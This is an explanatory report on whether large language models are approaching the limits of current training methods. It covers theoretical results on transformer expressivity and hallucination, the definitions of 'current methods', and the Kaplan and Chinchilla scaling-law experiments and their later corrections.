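# How close language models are to the limits of current methods, and whether better algorithms will be found

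## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and solve problems. These models have improved because developers have used more and more computation to train them and because researchers have found better ways to use that computation. People disagree about how much further either source of improvement can go, and the debate took its present form in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

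GPT-4 was a clear advance over its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. It correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Like earlier GPT models, it invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and amount of computation, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could say little about where the advance came from.

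OpenAI's engineers first trained small models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4, fitted a curve to their errors at predicting text, and used it to predict GPT-4's final error with high accuracy. This shows that the known trend held as far as GPT-4, but not where it will stop holding. Error at predicting text is also not the same as skill. OpenAI gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have expected GPT-4 to do worse.

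In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that the field was at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that developers would improve them in other ways. TechCrunch and Wired reported the talk, and Meyer (2023) repeated TechCrunch's account on 18 April in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. Because OpenAI had the strongest model, his remark sounded like an admission that models were close to a limit. VentureBeat attributed the change to cost and diminishing returns, and AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) took him to mean that making models larger would not necessarily bring further advances.

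Altman's actual claim was narrower and concerned parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that hold what it has learned. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees 'end of an era' in number of parameters*, he compared the race for more parameters with the chip makers' old race for faster clock speeds, allowed that parameter counts might go on rising, and wanted the focus to be on capability. A smaller model can use as much computation as a larger one by training on more text, so his remark doesn't settle whether extra computation still improves models. He was right about size for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In a later talk at Stanford, covered in The Decoder's *Sam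 Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman called betting against scaling in general "quite misguided". His 2023 remark is poor evidence that a ceiling was near.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The first question is whether current methods have a ceiling close to the best present models, so that taking those methods further would bring little improvement. The second is whether researchers will find better methods. The third is whether those methods, if found, would run on computers that exist now or soon will. The answers are logically independent, and different combinations of them lead to quite different futures.

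If current methods are near a ceiling and nobody finds a way past it, progress will stall. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed four scenarios for 2030 for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 independent experts. The scenarios range from this kind of stagnation to accelerating progress.

Suppose the ceiling remains, but someone finds a better method that runs on existing machines. Capability could then jump, because nobody would have to wait for new data centres. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could complete that many runs each month. Anyone who found a method that did far more than GPT-4 with the same computation could use such capacity at once. This capacity is usually called a *hardware overhang*.

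A better method may also exist without the hardware to run it. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that nobody can compute AIXI, but that there are algorithms that approximate it and are sure to improve with more computation. The computation that the brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each equal step of improvement, so they remain of theoretical interest. The same Google DeepMind researchers also raise a less extreme possibility, a method that needs brain-like or analogue chips instead of the present kind.

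If current methods are far from their limits and no better ones are found, progress continues as fast as companies can buy chips and electricity. If better methods are also found, the two gains multiply, so a method three times as efficient, run on three times the hardware, matches the old method on nine times the hardware. Researchers express the gain from a better method as a *compute-equivalent gain*, meaning the increase in computation that would have had the same effect.

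The two questions are separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. Genewein and colleagues expect radically new methods to arrive mainly in response to hitting a ceiling, because researchers then have the most reason to look for them. If they are right, evidence that a ceiling is near is also weak evidence that the search for alternatives will intensify, though not that it will succeed.

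### How developers make a model, and how they count the cost

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of the input are relevant to each other. Their training starts with pretraining, in which the network receives billions or trillions of examples, mostly text. The network predicts the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error between the prediction and the token that actually follows. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting *base model* can continue any text but is awkward to use as an assistant. Most of GPT-4's skill at exams came from this stage. OpenAI found that the base model did as well on average as the finished one on multiple-choice questions.

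Post-training changes how the base model behaves and improves what it can do. Developers may train it on selected examples of good answers, or use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that led to good ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a reward based on human preferences. In a newer form, the reward comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. This kind of reward does not require anyone to have written down the solution, so it can in principle teach the model things that are missing from the training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, still classes post-training as moderately demanding in computation. Genewein and colleagues report that, more recently, it has begun to match and overtake pretraining in the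 computation it uses.

Inference is the use of a model after training. In inference-time reasoning, the model writes out a long chain of working before answering, which takes more computation per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that is ground and then drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends that answer. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and answers "coffee bean". Developers train models to do this largely with checkable rewards, and the gains have been greatest in mathematics, coding and science, where a machine or a person can verify the steps. The chains can also stray from the problem or repeat themselves, and the user still pays for them.

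Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI counts only the final training run, which excludes the experiments that led up to it and the computation the model uses after release. This can mislead when comparing models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but its development as a whole probably took more once experiments are included. Companies often do not publish training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, sometimes from only a remark about cost. Epoch AI started from Anthropic's comment that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and estimated between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

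### Ceilings in principle and practical ceilings

A method has a *ceiling in principle* if there is a level it cannot pass however many resources go into it. For example, text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor makes some error. The curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 includes a constant for this error, called the irreducible loss. More computation brings the model's error closer to this constant but never below it. Nobody knows what a model that reached the irreducible loss could do, so we cannot derive a firm limit on skill from the limit on prediction.

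A *practical ceiling* is the level beyond which further gains require more compute, data or money than anyone can supply. A method can have one even if nothing in the method itself limits its ability. For example, if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the step before, further steps are always possible in principle, but eventually no one can supply the computation. Approximations of AIXI show how far apart the two kinds of ceiling can be, since they improve without end in theory but stop improving almost at once in practice.

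Practical ceilings can change. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, about as large an increase over the models of the time as GPT-4 was over GPT-2, and that electric power would most likely be the first constraint. Cheaper power would raise that ceiling, and so would an algorithm that reached the same ability with half the computation, which is one reason better methods matter even to someone who only wants to scale up the present ones. The distinction between practical ceilings and ceilings in principle also limits what each kind of evidence can show. A theorem about a network design may establish a ceiling in principle, but a run of disappointing new models, however long, can at most suggest a practical one.

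### What counts as a current method

This report has not yet defined "current methods", and much of the disagreement about their limits is about what the term covers. For example, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could be seen as extending GPT-4's method or as replacing it.

There is a good case that training reasoning models with reinforcement learning extends the existing method. The network is still a transformer, pretraining still comes first, and GPT-4 had also gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI even prompted GPT-4 to write out its working when testing it on school mathematics. There is also a case for calling the newer training a replacement. It rewards the model for correct answers, whereas pretraining teaches it to predict the next word of human text. Reinforcement learning left GPT-4's exam performance roughly unchanged,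 but in a reasoning model it is meant to raise performance. The curve that forecast GPT-4's error so well describes only pretraining, so it can't be used to predict how far the newer training can go.

Neither side has the engineering wrong. What they disagree about is how to count, and the count decides the answer. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting diminishing returns from larger models. In Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, said that performance looked saturated in pretraining but that post-training still had plenty of headroom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* then found that since January 2025 improvement had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. If "current methods"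 means pretraining, this is the story of a ceiling that came into view, a new method that got past it, and hardware that was ready to run it. If the term includes post-training and reasoning, there was no ceiling and no new method, only a shift of effort within the old one. (The reports of a wall were second-hand and concerned returns on spending, so even on the first account they point to a practical ceiling.)

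People use "current methods" in three senses. The narrowest is *pretraining alone*, with a larger network, more text and more computation. People who say that scaling has slowed usually mean scaling in this sense.

A wider reading of "current methods" covers *pretraining with post-training and reasoning*, the whole process by which companies made their leading models in 2026. This is close to what Genewein and colleagues call the current paradigm, which also includes tools and document retrieval. They report a fairly broad consensus that this paradigm is not enough for human-level general intelligence, and they list missing pieces such as continual learning after release and a much longer working memory. Genewein and colleagues class these as evolutions of the paradigm because a large community is already working on them, and they reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely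 new architecture. Someone else could reasonably call continual learning a new method, and would then conclude from the same facts that current methods are closer to their limits.

The widest reading of "current methods" covers *any transformer*, however developers train it and whatever they attach to it. Only a different kind of network, such as Mamba, would then count as new. Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length. Proofs about what transformers can compute are most relevant to this reading. Without a qualifier, "current methods" means pretraining with post-training and reasoning.

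### What depends on the answer

This question matters most directly for forecasts of AI capability. Anyone who predicts an ability in 2030 by extending the trend in computation assumes that current methods won't reach a limit before then. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that the effective computation behind AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, will grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, and equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then. A single date for a future ability is therefore not very informative unless the forecaster also says which methods it assumes.

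Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure to train and run these models. That spending makes most sense if more computation keeps making the models more capable. A better algorithm could make the same data centres worth more, or it could let a competitor with far fewer chips catch up. Which happens depends on whether the algorithm's advantage grows with the amount of computation used.

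The question also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it at or just above the threshold. Epoch AI also points out that regulators would have to either handle a growing number of models above any fixed threshold or raise it over time. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let a developer match GPT-4's abilities with a training run below the threshold. Inference-time reasoning also adds ability through computation that the threshold does not count.

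## What mathematical theory proves about limits

Theorists have proved several limits on language models. Each proof applies only to a mathematical description of the system, so how much the limit matters depends on how closely the proof's assumptions match the systems that companies build.

### Answering in a single pass

The most precise results concern a transformer that answers a question immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it processes a long input in the same number of stages as a short one, and within each stage it handles all positions in the text in parallel. Developers like this design because they can spread the work over thousands of chips, but the network cannot take more consecutive steps when a problem needs them.

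Theorists make this exact by comparing the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into one output bit. In a threshold circuit, each gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot solve anything outside TC⁰. The main assumption is that the numbers inside the transformer have at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens. This is generous, since real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Earlier papers proved that transformers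 can compute anything a computer can, but they assumed infinitely precise numbers.

One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out how a row of five objects ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The order of the instructions matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two objects and then moving the first one to the end gives ACDEB, while the reverse order gives CBDEA. With only two objects, a shallow circuit could solve the problem easily, because each instruction either swaps them or does nothing, so the circuit only has to check whether the number of swaps is even. Nobody knows how to solve the five-object problem by counting. One can follow the instructions one at a time, or combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. Either way, the number of consecutive rounds grows with the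 list. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), theorists widely conjecture that the problem is outside TC⁰. If they are right, every single-pass transformer has a list length beyond which it gets some lists wrong.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the number of layers is fixed and the width grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, there is a size at which no such transformer evaluates every expression correctly. The proof translates any formula built from true and false values into an arithmetic expression with the same result. A transformer that could evaluate all the arithmetic expressions could therefore evaluate all the formulas, which a TC⁰ circuit presumably can't.

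The word "presumably" is needed because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that an unconditional proof is hard to get because, for transformers that read text in both directions, it would also establish new limits on a family of circuits that the standard techniques cannot handle. Few theorists doubt the conjectures, though, and the results have a more serious weakness.

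The greater weakness of these theorems is that they apply only to long enough inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, the longest text that a model can take in. The pairing method needs only 18 rounds for a list of that many instructions, so a network with several dozen layers may have enough depth for any list that fits. The theorems don't address whether training would find the right parameters.

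Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that parallelism itself causes the limit, so any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would share it. They called the idea speculative and said the restriction might even help a network learn. If they are right, a replacement for the transformer that trained as fast on the same chips would probably have the same weakness in a single pass, and would need more steps to overcome it.

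### What written-out reasoning adds, and what it costs

The 2022 proof does not cover models that write out their working and read it back as input. Such a model can solve the rearrangement problem by writing down the row after each instruction. Each step requires only the latest row and the next instruction, so it is equally difficult however long the list is. A list of n instructions takes about n written rows.

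In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The last column of the table ignores constant factors, so it gives only rough sizes.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve | Steps when n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | 0 |
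| About log n | Little more, and no known problem benefits | 13 |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading, including the rearrangement problem | 10,000 |
| About n² | Also whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points | 100 million |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n | Depends on the power |

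A transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, does in t steps. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, and attention retrieves whatever the machine needs from its earlier steps. This construction needs slightly unusual attention and normalisation (the rescaling of numbers between layers). Even without those special assumptions, a transformer that writes t tokens can do no more than a Turing machine could in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

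Written reasoning therefore turns a theoretical limit into a practical one. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for that many steps is likely intractable, and the table shows how quickly the required computation grows. Problems that remain out of reach at any practical length are mostly hard for ordinary computers too. Genewein and colleagues count such limits among those that apply to every AI system, and add that they often concern the worst case, so good approximate solutions can take far less computation. Of the three senses of "current methods", the theorem about TC⁰ limits only pretraining alone, when the model answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal cited failures of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems of this kind in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

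A *looped* transformer can also get more steps without writing, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises proofs that a looped model can do every deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds, and that when both have only about log n rounds, the looped model can do strictly more. The pairing method suggests that this is because each round of a loop can update every position at once, while a round of writing adds a single token.

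### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

Reasoning steps help with problems whose answer follows from the question, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's date of birth. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model has to invent some arbitrary facts, meaning ones that no pattern reveals. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur.

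Suppose that many birthdays appear in the training text exactly once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to birthdays that weren't in its training text. The text doesn't show which of the possible dates are true, so most of the unseen birthdays the model generates are false. This result holds for any network design, even when the training text contains no errors. It doesn't cover facts that appear many times, or systematic ones such as the results of sums.

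The theorem applies to a model that faithfully imitates text, and a finished assistant need not be one. An assistant that answered only when it knew, and otherwise said so, would state no falsehoods but would not be calibrated in this sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025), published by OpenAI, shows that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. The paper attributes the persistence of guessing in assistants largely to tests. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold and subtract points for errors accordingly.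 At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. On this account, a good part of the problem lies in the incentives, which developers can change without a new kind of network.

### When the prompt does not settle the answer

Other theorists have proved that every computable class of models must sometimes hallucinate. They use diagonalisation, which constructs a task on which each model in a list fails at least one item. Majumdar (2026) objects in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that such proofs do not show how often a model will fail on a given task, and proposes a limit that depends on the task.

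The *reliability ceiling* R is the share of the uncertainty about the desired answer that the prompt removes. Eight equally likely answers amount to three bits of uncertainty. If a prompt narrows them to two, one bit remains and R is two thirds. Majumdar proves that a model's output can never carry more than this share of the information in the desired answer. The proof uses the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a message cannot add information about its source. The result holds for any architecture and any amount of compute, and its main assumption is that the model sees only the prompt.

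Someone could often supply the missing information, such as a firm's internal documents or the details of a vague specification. Majumdar proves that retrieval, worked examples and tools can raise the ceiling by at most the amount that this missing information lowers it. The rest of the shortfall comes from subjective questions, which have no fixed answer. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1, so the theorem sets no limit in the areas where training with checkable rewards has brought the greatest gains.

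Elsewhere, the ceiling depends on what counts as success. Two correct programs may differ in every line, and Majumdar gets a ceiling of 1 for code only by treating programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. Treating all good poems as equivalent could raise the ceiling for poetry in the same way. A low R for a poem means that a model cannot predict which poem a particular reader has in mind, but the model may still write very good poems. Majumdar finds that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near 100%. This fits the theory but does not test it closely, since nobody can observe R directly.

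Majumdar also proves that reliability falls as outputs get longer. If a model that is still on track has at least a probability ε of making a mistake that spoils the whole output at each token, the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). With ε at one in a thousand, that limit is 37% after 1,000 tokens and under 1% after 5,000. The proof assumes that later tokens can never repair an earlier mistake, but a person or a reasoning model may notice a mistake and correct it. Majumdar shows that a checker that finds and corrects errors along the way reduces the extra damage that early errors do later.

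Majumdar's further claim, that errors stay local in code but spread through a whole poem, has weaker support. The bound for code still allows the extra damage to grow exponentially. Majumdar also observes that the damage can't grow faster than exponentially in any task, so a bound of the same form holds for poems too.

### The missing theory of scaling laws

None of these results predicts how fast a model improves as developers scale it up. For that they rely on a fitted formula, a scaling law, in which the error at predicting text is

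L(p, n) = H + a·p^(−α) + b·n^(−β),

where p is the number of parameters, n the amount of training text, and H the irreducible loss. The constants a, b, α and β come from experiments. A theory that derived them, and showed when the formula fails, would come closest to answering whether current methods have a ceiling.

Majumdar derives a version in which only the larger of the two shrinking terms counts, so enlarging the model far beyond what the data can support, or adding data far beyond what the model can use, gains almost nothing. In this version, giving the model more context can also lower H. The derivation assumes that patterns in text follow power laws and that the network's errors behave like those of kernel ridge regression, a much simpler statistical method. It explains the power law in a large transformer only if the transformer learns the way kernel ridge regression does.

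*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review by twelve statisticians, reports that nobody has rigorously analysed scaling laws for transformers or attention, the designs in which researchers first documented the laws. Proofs have advanced from linear regression to simplified networks with random features, and recently to shallow networks that learn their own features. The review leaves open which properties of the data produce a power law, when the law breaks down, and what happens when fresh text runs short and developers train on the same text repeatedly. Another open problem is to find a law that combines training compute with compute at the time of use, which reasoning models would need.

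Less general theories have gone further. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how fast the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of the paper's own experiments, which trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. It covers only the case where data is the scarce resource, and such experiments are tiny compared with a commercial training run.

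Researchers also disagree about whether text causes scaling laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs followed scaling laws even though the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. Theorists can't derive where the curve will bend until they know why it has its shape.

### The upper end of machine intelligence

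One branch of theory describes the best possible agent rather than the limits of present ones. AIXI, an incomputable ideal agent, treats every computable world as a hypothesis about its environment. It gives simpler worlds more initial weight, revises the weights as evidence arrives, and chooses actions by planning over all the weighted hypotheses. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter similarly defined a score of general intelligence as an agent's weighted average reward over all computable tasks. A task whose shortest description as a program has K bits gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves its weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, though a specialised program can beat it on a particular set of tasks.

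Genewein and colleagues use this ideal to argue that current methods might take AI much further. Theoretical work suggests that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They see a large network trained to predict internet text as an approximation of that predictor with limited resources. Adding search and planning would bring it closer to AIXI. They find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to extending this approach well beyond human level, but call their own arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

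The argument needs a network that can express the right computation and a training procedure that can find it. If the usual conjectures hold, a model can't express that computation in a single pass and has to take further steps. Whether training can find it remains largely open, since proving that suitable parameters exist doesn't guarantee that training will reach them. Genewein and colleagues also list limits that no AI could escape, such as the speed of light and the existence of problems that no algorithm can solve, but concede that these rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Similarly, nobody can use the narrower theorems about transformers and text predictors to work out the level of ability at which current methods will stop, or when they will reach it.

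## Scaling experiments and what more compute buys

Theorists can't yet derive the curve that relates compute to error, so researchers measure it. They fix a recipe (a network design, a collection of text and a set of training choices) and train dozens or hundreds of fairly small models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They record each model's error, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the error of models too expensive to train just for an experiment.

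The error they record is the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14% on a typical token.

### From two terms to one

The scaling law in the previous section has one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the amount of text grows. Compute ties the two together. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so a run with p parameters and n tokens costs C ≈ 6pn. With a fixed C, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and some split in between gives the lowest loss. A little calculus shows that the best p grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best n in proportion to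 C^(α/(α+β)). With these values, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the law becomes

L(C) = H + k·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β).

H is still the irreducible loss. The other term is the *reducible error*, the only part that more compute can lower, and the exponent γ determines how fast it falls.

### Two experiments that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell along a smooth power law over the whole range. Their formula had no term for irreducible loss, although they noted that the loss had to level off eventually. They found that a developer should spend extra compute mostly on making the model larger. With ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times as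 large but would need less than twice as much text.

This advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they held compute fixed at each of nine levels and varied the size of the model. At each level, the loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point showed the best size. They concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher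 across a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher. The new proportions saved compute, by a factor that grows with the size of the run.

The learning-rate schedule explains little of the disagreement, though Hoffmann and colleagues thought it was the main cause. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on one fixed schedule designed for very long runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of its two datasets, the best model size at first grew as C^0.84. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered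 the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the remaining settings separately for each model size gave 0.50, which is the Chinchilla result, and this last setup didn't lower the learning rate at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the largest of these causes by algebra, using only published information. The parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out make up a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a big one. Leaving them out bends the curve at small scale, so a straight line fitted there gives wrong predictions for large models. This way of counting parameters seemed harmless in the experiments, but it led developers to build models several times too large for their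 training text.

Chinchilla's formula had a fault too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published chart and refitted the curve. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published numbers contained a rounding error large enough to matter. The original paper's confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs. Correcting the formula lowers the optimum from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

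The ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some models on far more text per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the remaining reducible error by the same fraction each time. Halving that error requires 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, where γ is the scaling exponent, so the compute needed depends heavily on γ. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a γ of 0.093 in their own small transformers, and Porian and colleagues measured about 0.1. For Chinchilla, Gundlach and colleagues give 0.154, while Pearce and Song derive 0.155 from the published constants and 0.178 from the corrected ones.

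| Experiment | γ | Reducible error removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700 times |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit | 0.178 | 34% | about 49 times |

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 doesn't belong in this table, because it describes how fast the whole loss falls with compute rather than the reducible part. Taken literally, it means that halving the whole loss takes about a million times as much compute.

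The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes a little over three years and a 1,700-fold increase a little over five. The exponents differ partly because the studies used different text and split it into tokens differently. Gundlach and colleagues also used models of at most 29 million parameters, while the Chinchilla experiments went up to 16 billion. The Chinchilla figures are probably the better guide here, though even those models were far smaller than commercial ones.

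The corrected formula also gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement remained. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training text, it predicts a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so only about 0.16, or 8%, is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range for GPT-4's training compute. This would lower the loss to about 1.90 and raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 15%.

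In terms of prediction error, that is close to the method's limit. But the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the bar exam shows how much difference the last few percent might make. The irreducible part of the error is also uncertain. The published Chinchilla fit put it at 1.69, which would leave about 0.23 of reducible error at the same point, almost 50% more.

### How far outside the data the curve can be trusted

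Loss has fallen smoothly with more compute within the range these experiments cover. Porian and colleagues checked their curve by training one larger model with the settings it recommended, and the model's loss was what they expected. OpenAI extrapolated much further, accurately forecasting GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

However, predicting the loss for a given amount of compute is much easier than predicting the compute needed for a given loss. The curve is so flat at Chinchilla's scale that lowering the loss by another 0.02, about 1% of the total, takes roughly twice the compute, so a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted compute.

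*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how large this second kind of error can be. The study used the standard procedure to fit four sets of scaling data from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's data for Llama 3. It then searched for other values of the formula's five constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training run in each set. Depending on the dataset, equally good curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure often stopped at a fit worse than the best available, but better fitting doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

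We can't tell from the data which of these curves is right, because a curve that falls quickly to a high floor and one that falls slowly to a low floor look almost the same over a short range. They separate only at larger scales, where nobody has trained a model. Differences in setup, evaluation and curve fitting add to the uncertainty. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that these differences can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

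A power law with a floor flattens only as it approaches that floor, so fitting one assumes that the curve won't flatten earlier. If it did, at a scale beyond the experiments, even a careful fit wouldn't show it. Hoffmann and colleagues did see slight curvature in their own results, with small and large models giving different projections, but left it for future work. The experiments also mostly assume that each token of text is new to the model, so they can't predict what happens when a developer has to reuse text many times.

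Finally, a scaling exponent is specific to the training recipe it was measured on. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs, the standard networks before the transformer, had a lower exponent than transformers in their experiments. A researcher who fitted a curve to LSTMs in 2016 would have learned very little about what later language models would be able to do. A curve fitted to transformers is just as limited as a guide to whatever might replace them.

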